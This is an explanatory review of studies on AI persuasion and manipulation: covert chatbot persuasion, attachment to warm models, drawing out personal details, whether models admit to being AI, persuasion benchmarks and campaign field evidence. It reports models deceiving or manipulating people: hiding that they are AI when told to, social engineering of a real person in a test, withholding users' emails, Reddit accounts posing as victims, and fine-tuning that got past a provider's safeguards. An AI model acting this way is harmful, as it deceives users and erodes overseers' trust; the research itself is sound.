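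The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service. By the end, 60% had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once.

During the first four weeks, the researchers ran a separate test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot presented either a favourable view of social media or a balanced one. The table compares the results.

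| Type of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, basic income, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert, basic income, people the chatbot actually argued with | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| Favourable view of social media, on request | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

If basic income had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

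The second row corrects for people who never received the treatment. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a lack of opportunities to persuade can't fully explain why the covert effect was smaller.

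Timing and length probably matter too. The open conversation took place just before the final questions, whereas most covert arguments came days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, though this group was not chosen at random. The covert passages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

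More frequent exposure did not make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. Opinions changed by similar amounts in both groups, though both averages are low.

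The social media test suggests that a hidden slant can work when the user is already discussing the subject. The slant had about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, though this comparison is rough because the two tests used different subjects and questions. Three weeks later, the slant's effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, hidden promotion also worked on people who had come to the chatbot to choose a book.

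Even though the chatbot was subtle, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, although they sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment. A company whose chatbot pushed harder might change more minds, but it would probably also lose more users.

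Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot was deliberately restrained and had no special training in persuasion. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. But many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, and a covert campaign on abortion or immigration would probably achieve less.

### Attachment

People may be easier to manipulate if they see a chatbot as a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how this kind of attachment develops. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

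The researchers used a *steering vector* to create versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed only in how strongly they sought a relationship. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a particular behaviour. Adding the full vector produced a warm model that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had human experiences, while subtracting it produced a cold, formal one. They tested five strengths between −1 and +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

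The table compares the relationship-seeking models with the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (may be zero) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
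| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

The warm models lost much of their appeal over time, going from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session to 4 points more in the twentieth. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about conversations ending, by 1.9 points a week across all the models and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

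Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5, and the warmest model put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of about 0.28, so a little more warmth would have moved it closer to the peak for attachment.

To avoid relying only on self-reported feelings, the researchers let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. After a month, 44% did. The odds were about half as high after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28%, so some of the goodbyes were probably ordinary politeness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

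Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treated as a sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but a quarter would show it by chance if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. Comparing groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked with a warm model than among those who talked with a cold one. It was about 9 points more common among people who talked with a warm model about emotional subjects than among those who talked with a cold one about politics.

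A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve or harm people's mental health or social lives, although it briefly lifted their mood. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped a little, not because the emotional ones did harm.

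The models in this study expressed emotions they may not have and described experiences they never had. This is misleading, and so an ingredient of manipulation, but the models had no goal beyond seeking a relationship. To test manipulation, researchers could have a warm and a cold model recommend the same poor product after four weeks and compare how many people buy it. The closest evidence so far comes from the eight-week experiment, in which covert persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 on the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

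### Guessing and drawing out personal details

A manipulator can also benefit from knowing things a person did not mean to reveal. AISI tested this with its detective game, in which the secret is a player's gender. According to Gausen, participants had an incentive not to give information away if their partner was an AI.

In 5,060 conversations, human detectives were right 53% of the time, the best ordinary model about 57%, and a fine-tuned open-weight model up to 74%. If half of the players were men and half were women, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people and ordinary models did barely better than chance.

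Gausen calls AI "superhuman" at extracting secret information, a word that suits the fine-tuned model better than the ordinary ones. If each figure came from a hypothetical 1,000 conversations, the 4-point gap between people and the best ordinary model would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. The fine-tuned model's result is more worrying, because anyone with the right data could train an open-weight model similarly. Even so, the fine-tuned model was wrong in at least a quarter of its conversations, and gender is much less useful to a manipulator than a person's debts or fears.

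People also give chatbots a lot of personal information directly, so the chatbots don't have to infer it. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all the models, and the warm models raised it by 2.5 points. *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, from King's College London, describes a study in which chatbots built to collect personal information obtained up to 12.5 times more of it from users. A ratio like this can look dramatic if ordinary chatbots collect very little. The researchers also found that users were largely unaware of the risk.

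Hiding the reason for a question to collect information is itself manipulation, because people reveal things they might otherwise have kept private. Guessing someone's gender only produces information that could be used to manipulate them. It is less clear whether such information makes a model much better at changing minds, since personal data added less than half a point to persuasion in AISI's political experiments. It may be more useful for finding a particular weakness, such as a recent bereavement, than for arguing about tax policy.

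### Do models admit to being AI?

Some manipulation works only if the victim believes they are talking to a human. A chatbot on a dating site, for example, can't exploit someone's hope of meeting a partner if it admits that it is an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open and closed models admit this when a user asks, using 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests.

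Only direct questions about whether the model was human or an AI counted. A model playing a character could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can perform, but it could not truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?"

Models often admitted to being AI when told only to be helpful assistants. They did so much less often when playing a human character, and almost never when told to hide that they were AI. The results also varied widely between developers and between text and speech. The AI Security Institute's later test, *RealityTest*, uses questions based on how real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI.

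These tests measure how models behave, not how their answers affect people, so they cover only one part of manipulation. They also show that the honesty of ordinary models offers little protection against someone determined to use them to deceive, because a single instruction can make the models dishonest.

Knowing that a persuader is an AI may not make much difference in a political argument, since an AI label barely reduced persuasion in the experiment on chatbot notices. But a scam can depend entirely on a false identity, as when someone sends money to a caller with their daughter's voice. An honest answer to "Are you a human?" would end that scam.

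### Scams

AISI has also tested how much language models can help criminals commit fraud. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI gave 14 models long tasks that copied the steps of real crimes. The models provided little practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models, which lack the usual safeguards, posed a higher risk than closed ones.

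These tests measure how much a model helps a criminal, not how well it can fool a victim. A fraudster may need little help with planning but gain a great deal from a chatbot that can hold hundreds of friendly conversations at once. The tests also covered only text, so they leave out cloned voices.

Models may also try to deceive people when no criminal is involved. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned activity that included a model using social engineering on a real person during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests.

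## Why can tests not set an upper limit on what a model could do?

A persuasion test shows what one model achieved with particular instructions and training, in a limited time, with one audience. The score is a *lower bound* on the model's capability, meaning the model can do at least this well under those conditions and might do better with another approach. To establish an *upper bound*, researchers would need evidence that no approach could exceed it. Finding many strategies that fall short of it is only weak evidence.

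In the donation experiment, the confidence interval for AI's effect ran from 16.6 to 26.0 pence. The 26 pence is the upper estimate of the average effect of Claude Opus 4.6, with one set of instructions, on people deciding what to do with a £1 bonus. It is not an upper limit on what the model could do, because the model could have raised more with different instructions.

A test that finds no significant increase doesn't set an upper limit either. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than earlier models. But on one measure, the odds of changing someone's belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. The error bars were so wide that this increase could have been chance, but they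 also meant the test couldn't rule out a real doubling.

### Better elicitation keeps raising scores

*Elicitation* is the prompting, training and tools that evaluators use to get the best performance from a model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving a model internet access, having it write many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise one another. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more compute.

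That figure isn't specific to persuasion. If it did apply, the gain would be 1.1 to 2.1 points, based on the trend in AISI's political experiments (1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute). But single changes to training or instructions have added 2 to 3.5 points. Nobody knew the size of these gains until someone tried the changes, and many combinations have not been tried.

Linch gives an example of how much a test may underestimate a model. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors' ratings put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used GPT-4o on the forum itself, where their accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. On a bell curve, that is a rise from 0.8 to 2.1 standard deviations above the average.

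Better elicitation can't explain the whole gap, because the two studies measured different things and compared the model with different people. The Reddit accounts also lied, for example by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. But someone using a model to manipulate people would probably lie too, so a test limited to honest arguments may underestimate what that person could achieve.

### What researchers can't test, or haven't yet

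The covert Reddit study caused a backlash, and the researchers abandoned it. Most researchers accept that experiments must not cause real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and charities and left techniques that exploit vulnerable people to future work. Kowal and colleagues say nobody can ethically measure how well a model persuades people to support terrorism.

Even without this obstacle, ordinary experiments are too small to rule out rare successes. Suppose a model tries to persuade 3,000 people and none of them agrees. By a standard statistical rule (divide 3 by the number of people), the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a campaign that reached a million similar people would persuade about 1,000 of them. If the campaign were recruiting for a violent group, that would be a disaster, even though the average effect would be close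 to zero.

Most experiments also last only one short session, and even the eight-week covert study included too few persuasive conversations per person to show what repeated contact can do. Over months of contact, a chatbot could learn which arguments a person responds to, but it could also become tiresome or lose track of its aim.

Studies with people also take so long that newer models are usually available by the time the results appear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected their main data between October 2025 and May 2026, and the newest models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By the time they revised the study in November, Dementaviciute and colleagues had run automated tests on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Automated tests avoid the delay and most of the ethical problems, but their results for the same model can differ widely.

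### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them all on fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini played the persuadee in the seven tests that needed a simulated one, and GPT-4o was the judge in the three that needed an AI judge. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models followed their general capability, which they measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction-following.

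| What the model had to do | Type | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion on a social issue | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
| Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
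| Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| Convince the persuadee of a false fact | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Manipulation | Not calculated |

The tests use different scales, so the researchers compared how they ranked the models. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is:

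*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here is an example with five invented models.

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84 ÷ 120 = 0.3. E ranks last on both tests, but the winner of test 1 ranks fourth on test 2.

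The average correlation between the real tests was slightly lower still, at 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Random error explains little of this disagreement. When the researchers split each test's questions into random halves, the two halves usually ranked the models similarly. The debate test was the exception, partly because of a limit on message length, so the average correlation of 0.25 between tests leaves it out. Correcting for the remaining error raised that average only to 0.29. With a different selection of models, the average could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Even 0.5 would be well below 0.7, a common standard for two tests meant to measure the same thing.

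The tests agreed mostly about the weaker models, which ranked near the bottom on nearly all of them. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five that they used through online services, which included the four most capable. Five models are too few for a reliable figure, but the most capable models matter most for safety.

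The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another (a correlation of 0.56). The three remaining manipulation tests showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the other five (0.06). Dementaviciute and colleagues looked at eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and after correcting for that, this pattern could be due to chance. General capability also accounts for part of the agreement, since removing its influence lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. The test on social issues ranked the models more like the capability measure did than like any other persuasion test.

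These results apply to the adapted tests, which can differ a lot from the originals. But the results make it hard to treat persuasiveness as a single quantity that one test could set an upper limit for. A model that scores low on one test may still score very high on another.

### Ability and willingness

A model can also score low because it refuses the task. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so the zeros had lowered it by about a quarter. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the codeword game, and both it and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every request to play a con artist.

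Some refusals are harder to spot. In the false-fact test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of arguing for it. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

A simple calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking:

*score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting*

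GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 36% of the tasks and succeeded in 91% of those, so it would score about 33% overall if the corrections never convinced anyone of the false claim. A less skilful model that succeeded at the median rate but attempted 88% of the tasks, as the most willing model did, would score 55%. However, the 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's skill, because the claims it agreed to support may have been easier ones.

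FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval measures only models' willingness to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 statements in conversation with a simulated persuadee who disagreed. The statements ranged from harmless opinions to calls for violence and child abuse. Another model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, whether or not it worked. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time.

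GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The researchers retrained it through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using a method that gets past the service's checks. This raised its attempt rate in the five categories of harm from 48–91% to 93–100%. A test of the original model would have recorded many refusals that a determined user could remove.

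In February 2026, FAR.AI found that two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics, while a third, Gemini 3 Pro, did so on nearly all of them. Gemini's rate was about 90% when the model was set to do little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it was set to do a lot. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude show that developers can make such attempts rare, but a low attempt rate doesn't show how persuasive a model would be without its safeguards.

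Models' willingness to manipulate also changes with the situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including haggling over tokens, selling a faulty product and sorting someone's email. The study varied whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between the models' rankings in different settings was 0.055. With only six models, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 by chance, so the correlations for particular pairs of settings mean little. But the low average is consistent with the disagreement among the manipulation tests run by Dementaviciute and colleagues.

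In the haggling game, five of the models almost stopped lying when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain, but Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. In the email task, the model had a hidden instruction to keep certain messages, such as billing complaints, from the user. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing, even with permission to manipulate. With the same permission, Llama mishandled the targeted messages 72 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. Someone who tested only Claude in the email task, or only those five models in the haggling game with a heavy penalty, might wrongly conclude that models don't manipulate.

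Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether the models recognised the scenarios as tests. A model that recognised them might behave better than it would in ordinary use, and its score would then be too low even as a measure of willingness.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Simulated persuadees let researchers run experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes an experiment that needed more than 135,000 persuasion attempts per model, some involving propaganda. Reusing the same simulated persuadee also makes models easier to compare.

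A simulated person may not change their mind as a real one would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with the real people they represented. None of the models reproduced the opinions people started with, and without those opinions, the models also changed their views differently from people. When the researchers supplied realistic starting opinions, some models no longer differed significantly from people, but this doesn't prove that they respond in the same way.

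The designer's instructions can largely determine how resistant a simulated persuadee is. In the harmless-request test run by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the persuadee accepted almost every request unless the researchers instructed it to resist. In the meat test, the models ranked differently with an easily persuaded persuadee than with a stubborn one, with a correlation of −0.30. The success rate in such a test therefore depends partly on how the researchers instruct the persuadee, and is weak evidence of how many real people would give in.

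Simulated persuadees and judges may also prefer different arguments from those real people prefer. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers preferred persuasion with more emotional resonance, while AI judges favoured a more formal structure. AI researchers are not typical of the public, but a model trained to satisfy those judges might have learned a style that even these researchers liked less. The persuading model can also behave differently with a simulated partner. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

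Simulated persuadees can be made more realistic. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it after every message. This simulated persuadee scored 81 on a measure of how closely belief changes resembled those of people, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary simulated persuadees.

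Even tests on simulated people wouldn't provide an upper bound. Researchers can check a simulation only against how people have responded to arguments so far, so it may be wrong about a strategy that nobody has tried on people. Simulated groups also vary less than real populations, according to earlier research discussed in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), so they may leave out the unusually susceptible people whom a manipulator would look for. For now, simulations are more useful for finding strategies worth testing on people than for showing that a model is safe.

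### Could there be a partial limit?

One might reply that testers could find a practical limit without trying every strategy. If the main source of AI's persuasiveness reaches diminishing returns, or if people resist beyond a certain point, AI can't become much more persuasive.

The best evidence for diminishing returns concerns the number of factual claims. In the slowdown experiment, an increase from about 12 to about 37 claims per conversation was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, whereas AISI's earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim would have predicted 7.5. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the effect roughly follows the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 to 37 is 1.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of about 2.6 points. To gain another 2.6 points, the AI would have to make about 74 claims.

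A logarithm keeps rising, though ever more slowly, so the limit has to come from how much the reader has time to read. In a typical conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words (about 6.5 messages of 294 words each), which take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Twice as many words would take 16 minutes, longer than the typical conversation in the study. Adding more claims therefore probably can't raise the effect much further in a short written chat.

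This limit applies only to adding claims, and a model can raise its score in other ways. AISI's reward model worked mostly without adding claims, and giving facts was the least effective way to get people to sign petitions. A chatbot that talks with someone every day also has more than 15 minutes to persuade them.

People's resistance to persuasion is harder to quantify. The only strict limit comes from the scale itself. If a control group's average agreement is 50 out of 100, no persuader can raise it by more than 50 points. That is several times the effects measured so far, so the limit rules out very little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that existing attitudes and limited attention have long made lasting changes of opinion rare, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. About half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking with the AI.

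But such figures don't show how well people would resist a better persuader than the ones they met. Belief in conspiracy theories once seemed very hard to change, but according to Linch, conversations with GPT-4 reduced it by 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and was far larger than in earlier attempts. An upper limit based on those earlier attempts would have been too low.

A limit is easier to defend if it applies only under stated conditions. The most persuasive combinations in AISI's political experiments had an average effect of about 16 points, so one short written chat with a similar model is unlikely to raise a similar group's average agreement by 40 points. There would be evidence for a tighter limit if several teams tried hard to beat the best score and gained less each time. That limit would still cover only the models, audiences and length of contact they had tried.

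## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

Persuasion in experiments probably carries over to ordinary life only in part. Researchers pay people to read what a chatbot writes, but when campaigns texted American voters in 2026, only about one in a hundred replied. Getting people to talk at all therefore matters more to a campaign than how persuasive each conversation is. The field evidence is thin, though, and most of it measures replies rather than changes of mind.

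### The sceptics' case

In the autumn of 2026, three writers who accept the experimental results questioned whether they carry over to ordinary life. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argued in September that persuading people is the "easy" part, that getting their attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

In November, Tadepalli added that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants agree to a long conversation full of information, they tend to trust the chatbot, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Tadepalli argues that if chatbots were as persuasive outside experiments, the results should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use them.

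Linch, writing in October for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have in the world. Linch also defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. A model could be more persuasive than champion debaters in a chat about pensions and still be mediocre at these other tasks.

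Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise similar doubts about their own results. Their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and it is hard to keep people talking that long without paying them. Identity checks on online platforms may also prevent AI accounts from reaching their intended audience. Across digital content generally, messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

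### Texting voters

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections used chatbots to text with voters, which offered a test of AI persuasion outside experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives figures from Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) covers a judicial election that April, in which Defend Our Courts texted undecided voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Tadepalli cites a third figure, from an unnamed campaign.

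| Who sent the texts | Number sent | Response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, by July 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |
| Defend Our Courts | Texts to over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% of voters |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% of voters |

Vector also says that 5 to 10% of people respond, which is several times the rate in the table. Both figures could be right if many voters received several texts, or if the firm doesn't count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation. Of those who respond, 10 to 20% exchange ten or more texts.

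These rates are weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbots were. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over only when the voter replies. In those campaigns, a voter who ignored the text never encountered the AI. The Wisconsin texts instead introduced the sender as a virtual assistant, but their response rate was about the same.

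Campaigns used the chatbots to record what voters cared about and only in some cases to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The figures from Vector and Wisconsin also have no control group, so they can't show whether the people who replied changed their views.

Phone calls had the same problem two years earlier. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reports that, according to a company that had made hundreds of thousands of automated calls, fewer than one in ten people picked up, whether the voice was human or AI. Most people who answered one campaign's AI calls hung up within seconds.

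### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identifies at least 164 of them by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate of $137 million by October, up from almost nothing in the previous election cycle. Tadepalli puts the final total at $187 million or more, with Republicans responsible for about 90%, and says that campaigns admitted the advertisements were not very effective.

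Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Even if such ads failed to persuade, that would be weak evidence about chatbots, because the ads use AI to make pictures rather than to hold a conversation.

Some voters may also react against AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the foundation of a trade association for political consultants, in which voters distrusted videos more when they carried an AI disclaimer, whether the videos were real or fake. But most voters would not have seen a disclaimer in 2026, because over 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg.

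### What an election result can show

Tadepalli also cites the election result. Republicans did most of the spending, so if AI advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This counts against a very large effect, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Polls taken after voters had seen the advertisements would already include any effect, so only late changes could show up as a polling error. Polls can also be off by several points for unrelated reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote.

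Taylor's victory in Wisconsin after the AI texts went out is no better as evidence, because the race was lopsided anyway. If each of the 10,000 people who replied had become 10 percentage points (an invented figure) more likely to vote for Taylor, the texts would have gained about 1,000 votes, too few to stand out in a statewide result.

Even a randomised experiment could miss an effect of this size. If 1% of voters reply and their support rises by 10 points, the average effect across everyone who received a text is 0.1 points. In a close race, researchers would need to know the votes of about 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they randomised only people who had already replied, they would need about 400 in each group.

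### Influence operations

Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on campaigns that used ChatGPT and were run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. The first report covered five campaigns and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels for how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. Many campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

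That report is more than two years old, and it covers only operations that OpenAI detected. Operations that are harder to notice may be more successful, and a group running an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in OpenAI's records. Writing posts also differs from holding conversations, where AI did best in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite 2026 reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, but those reports don't show that this works.

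Tadepalli also mentions that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, uncovered hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone, which is a reasonable guess but rests on personal impression.

### Voters before real elections

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Bailey and Torres summarise these experiments in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada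 and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

These results weaken the argument that AI persuades only people without firm views, since likely Trump voters had presumably already formed an opinion of Trump. The smaller effect in the United States fits Simon's point that settled views are harder to shift, although the three elections differed in other ways. But the researchers again recruited the participants, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could have attracted an audience itself. A shift of 3.9 points on the scale also doesn't mean that 3.9% of votes would change.

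### The Reddit trial

The University of Zurich trial on Reddit came closer to ordinary life because the people reading the AI's arguments were unpaid and did not know about the experiment. The secrecy also made the trial unethical, because the forum's users had not agreed to take part or to be lied to.

GPT-4o ranked higher on the forum than in OpenAI's earlier test, but this does not show that AI is more persuasive in ordinary life than in the laboratory, since OpenAI's test relied on contractors' ratings. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for using such ratings in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, because how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how many minds it changes.

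The AI also did not have to win people's attention, the obstacle that the sceptics emphasise, because people post on r/ChangeMyView to have others argue with them. The trial therefore suggests that a model can persuade strangers who are not paid to take part, provided they have asked for arguments.

### From one conversation to a campaign

Chen and colleagues treat political persuasion as two steps, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. A rough estimate for a whole campaign has to include both, as well as how much of the effect lasts:

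*people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that lasts*

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points straight afterwards and 5 points about a month later, so 38% of the increase lasted. If a campaign texted a million voters, 1% of them engaged, as in Wisconsin, and the chats had the same effect, about 490 more people would support the campaign's position a month later (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.13 × 0.38).

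The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | People persuaded |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 490 |
| AI is twice as persuasive | 990 |
| None of the effect fades | 1,300 |
| Only 14% of the effect lasts, as in the longest AISI follow-up | 180 |
| 5% of voters engage | 2,500 |
| Everyone engages, as in an experiment | 49,000 |

Doubling any term doubles the result, so the term that can change the most matters most. Here that is engagement, which could in principle rise a hundredfold. The effect of a conversation can change much less. AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters, so if the debaters had held all 10,000 conversations, they would have persuaded about 320 people, compared with 490 for AI.

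No campaign could find enough elite debaters. Holding 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, one at a time, would take more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of full-time work for one person. AI's practical advantage may lie more in being able to talk with everyone who replies than in arguing better.

The estimate of 490 is probably too high. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many text exchanges are also very short. If the campaign had its full effect only on the roughly 15% of people who exchange ten or more texts, and no effect on the rest, it would persuade about 70 people.

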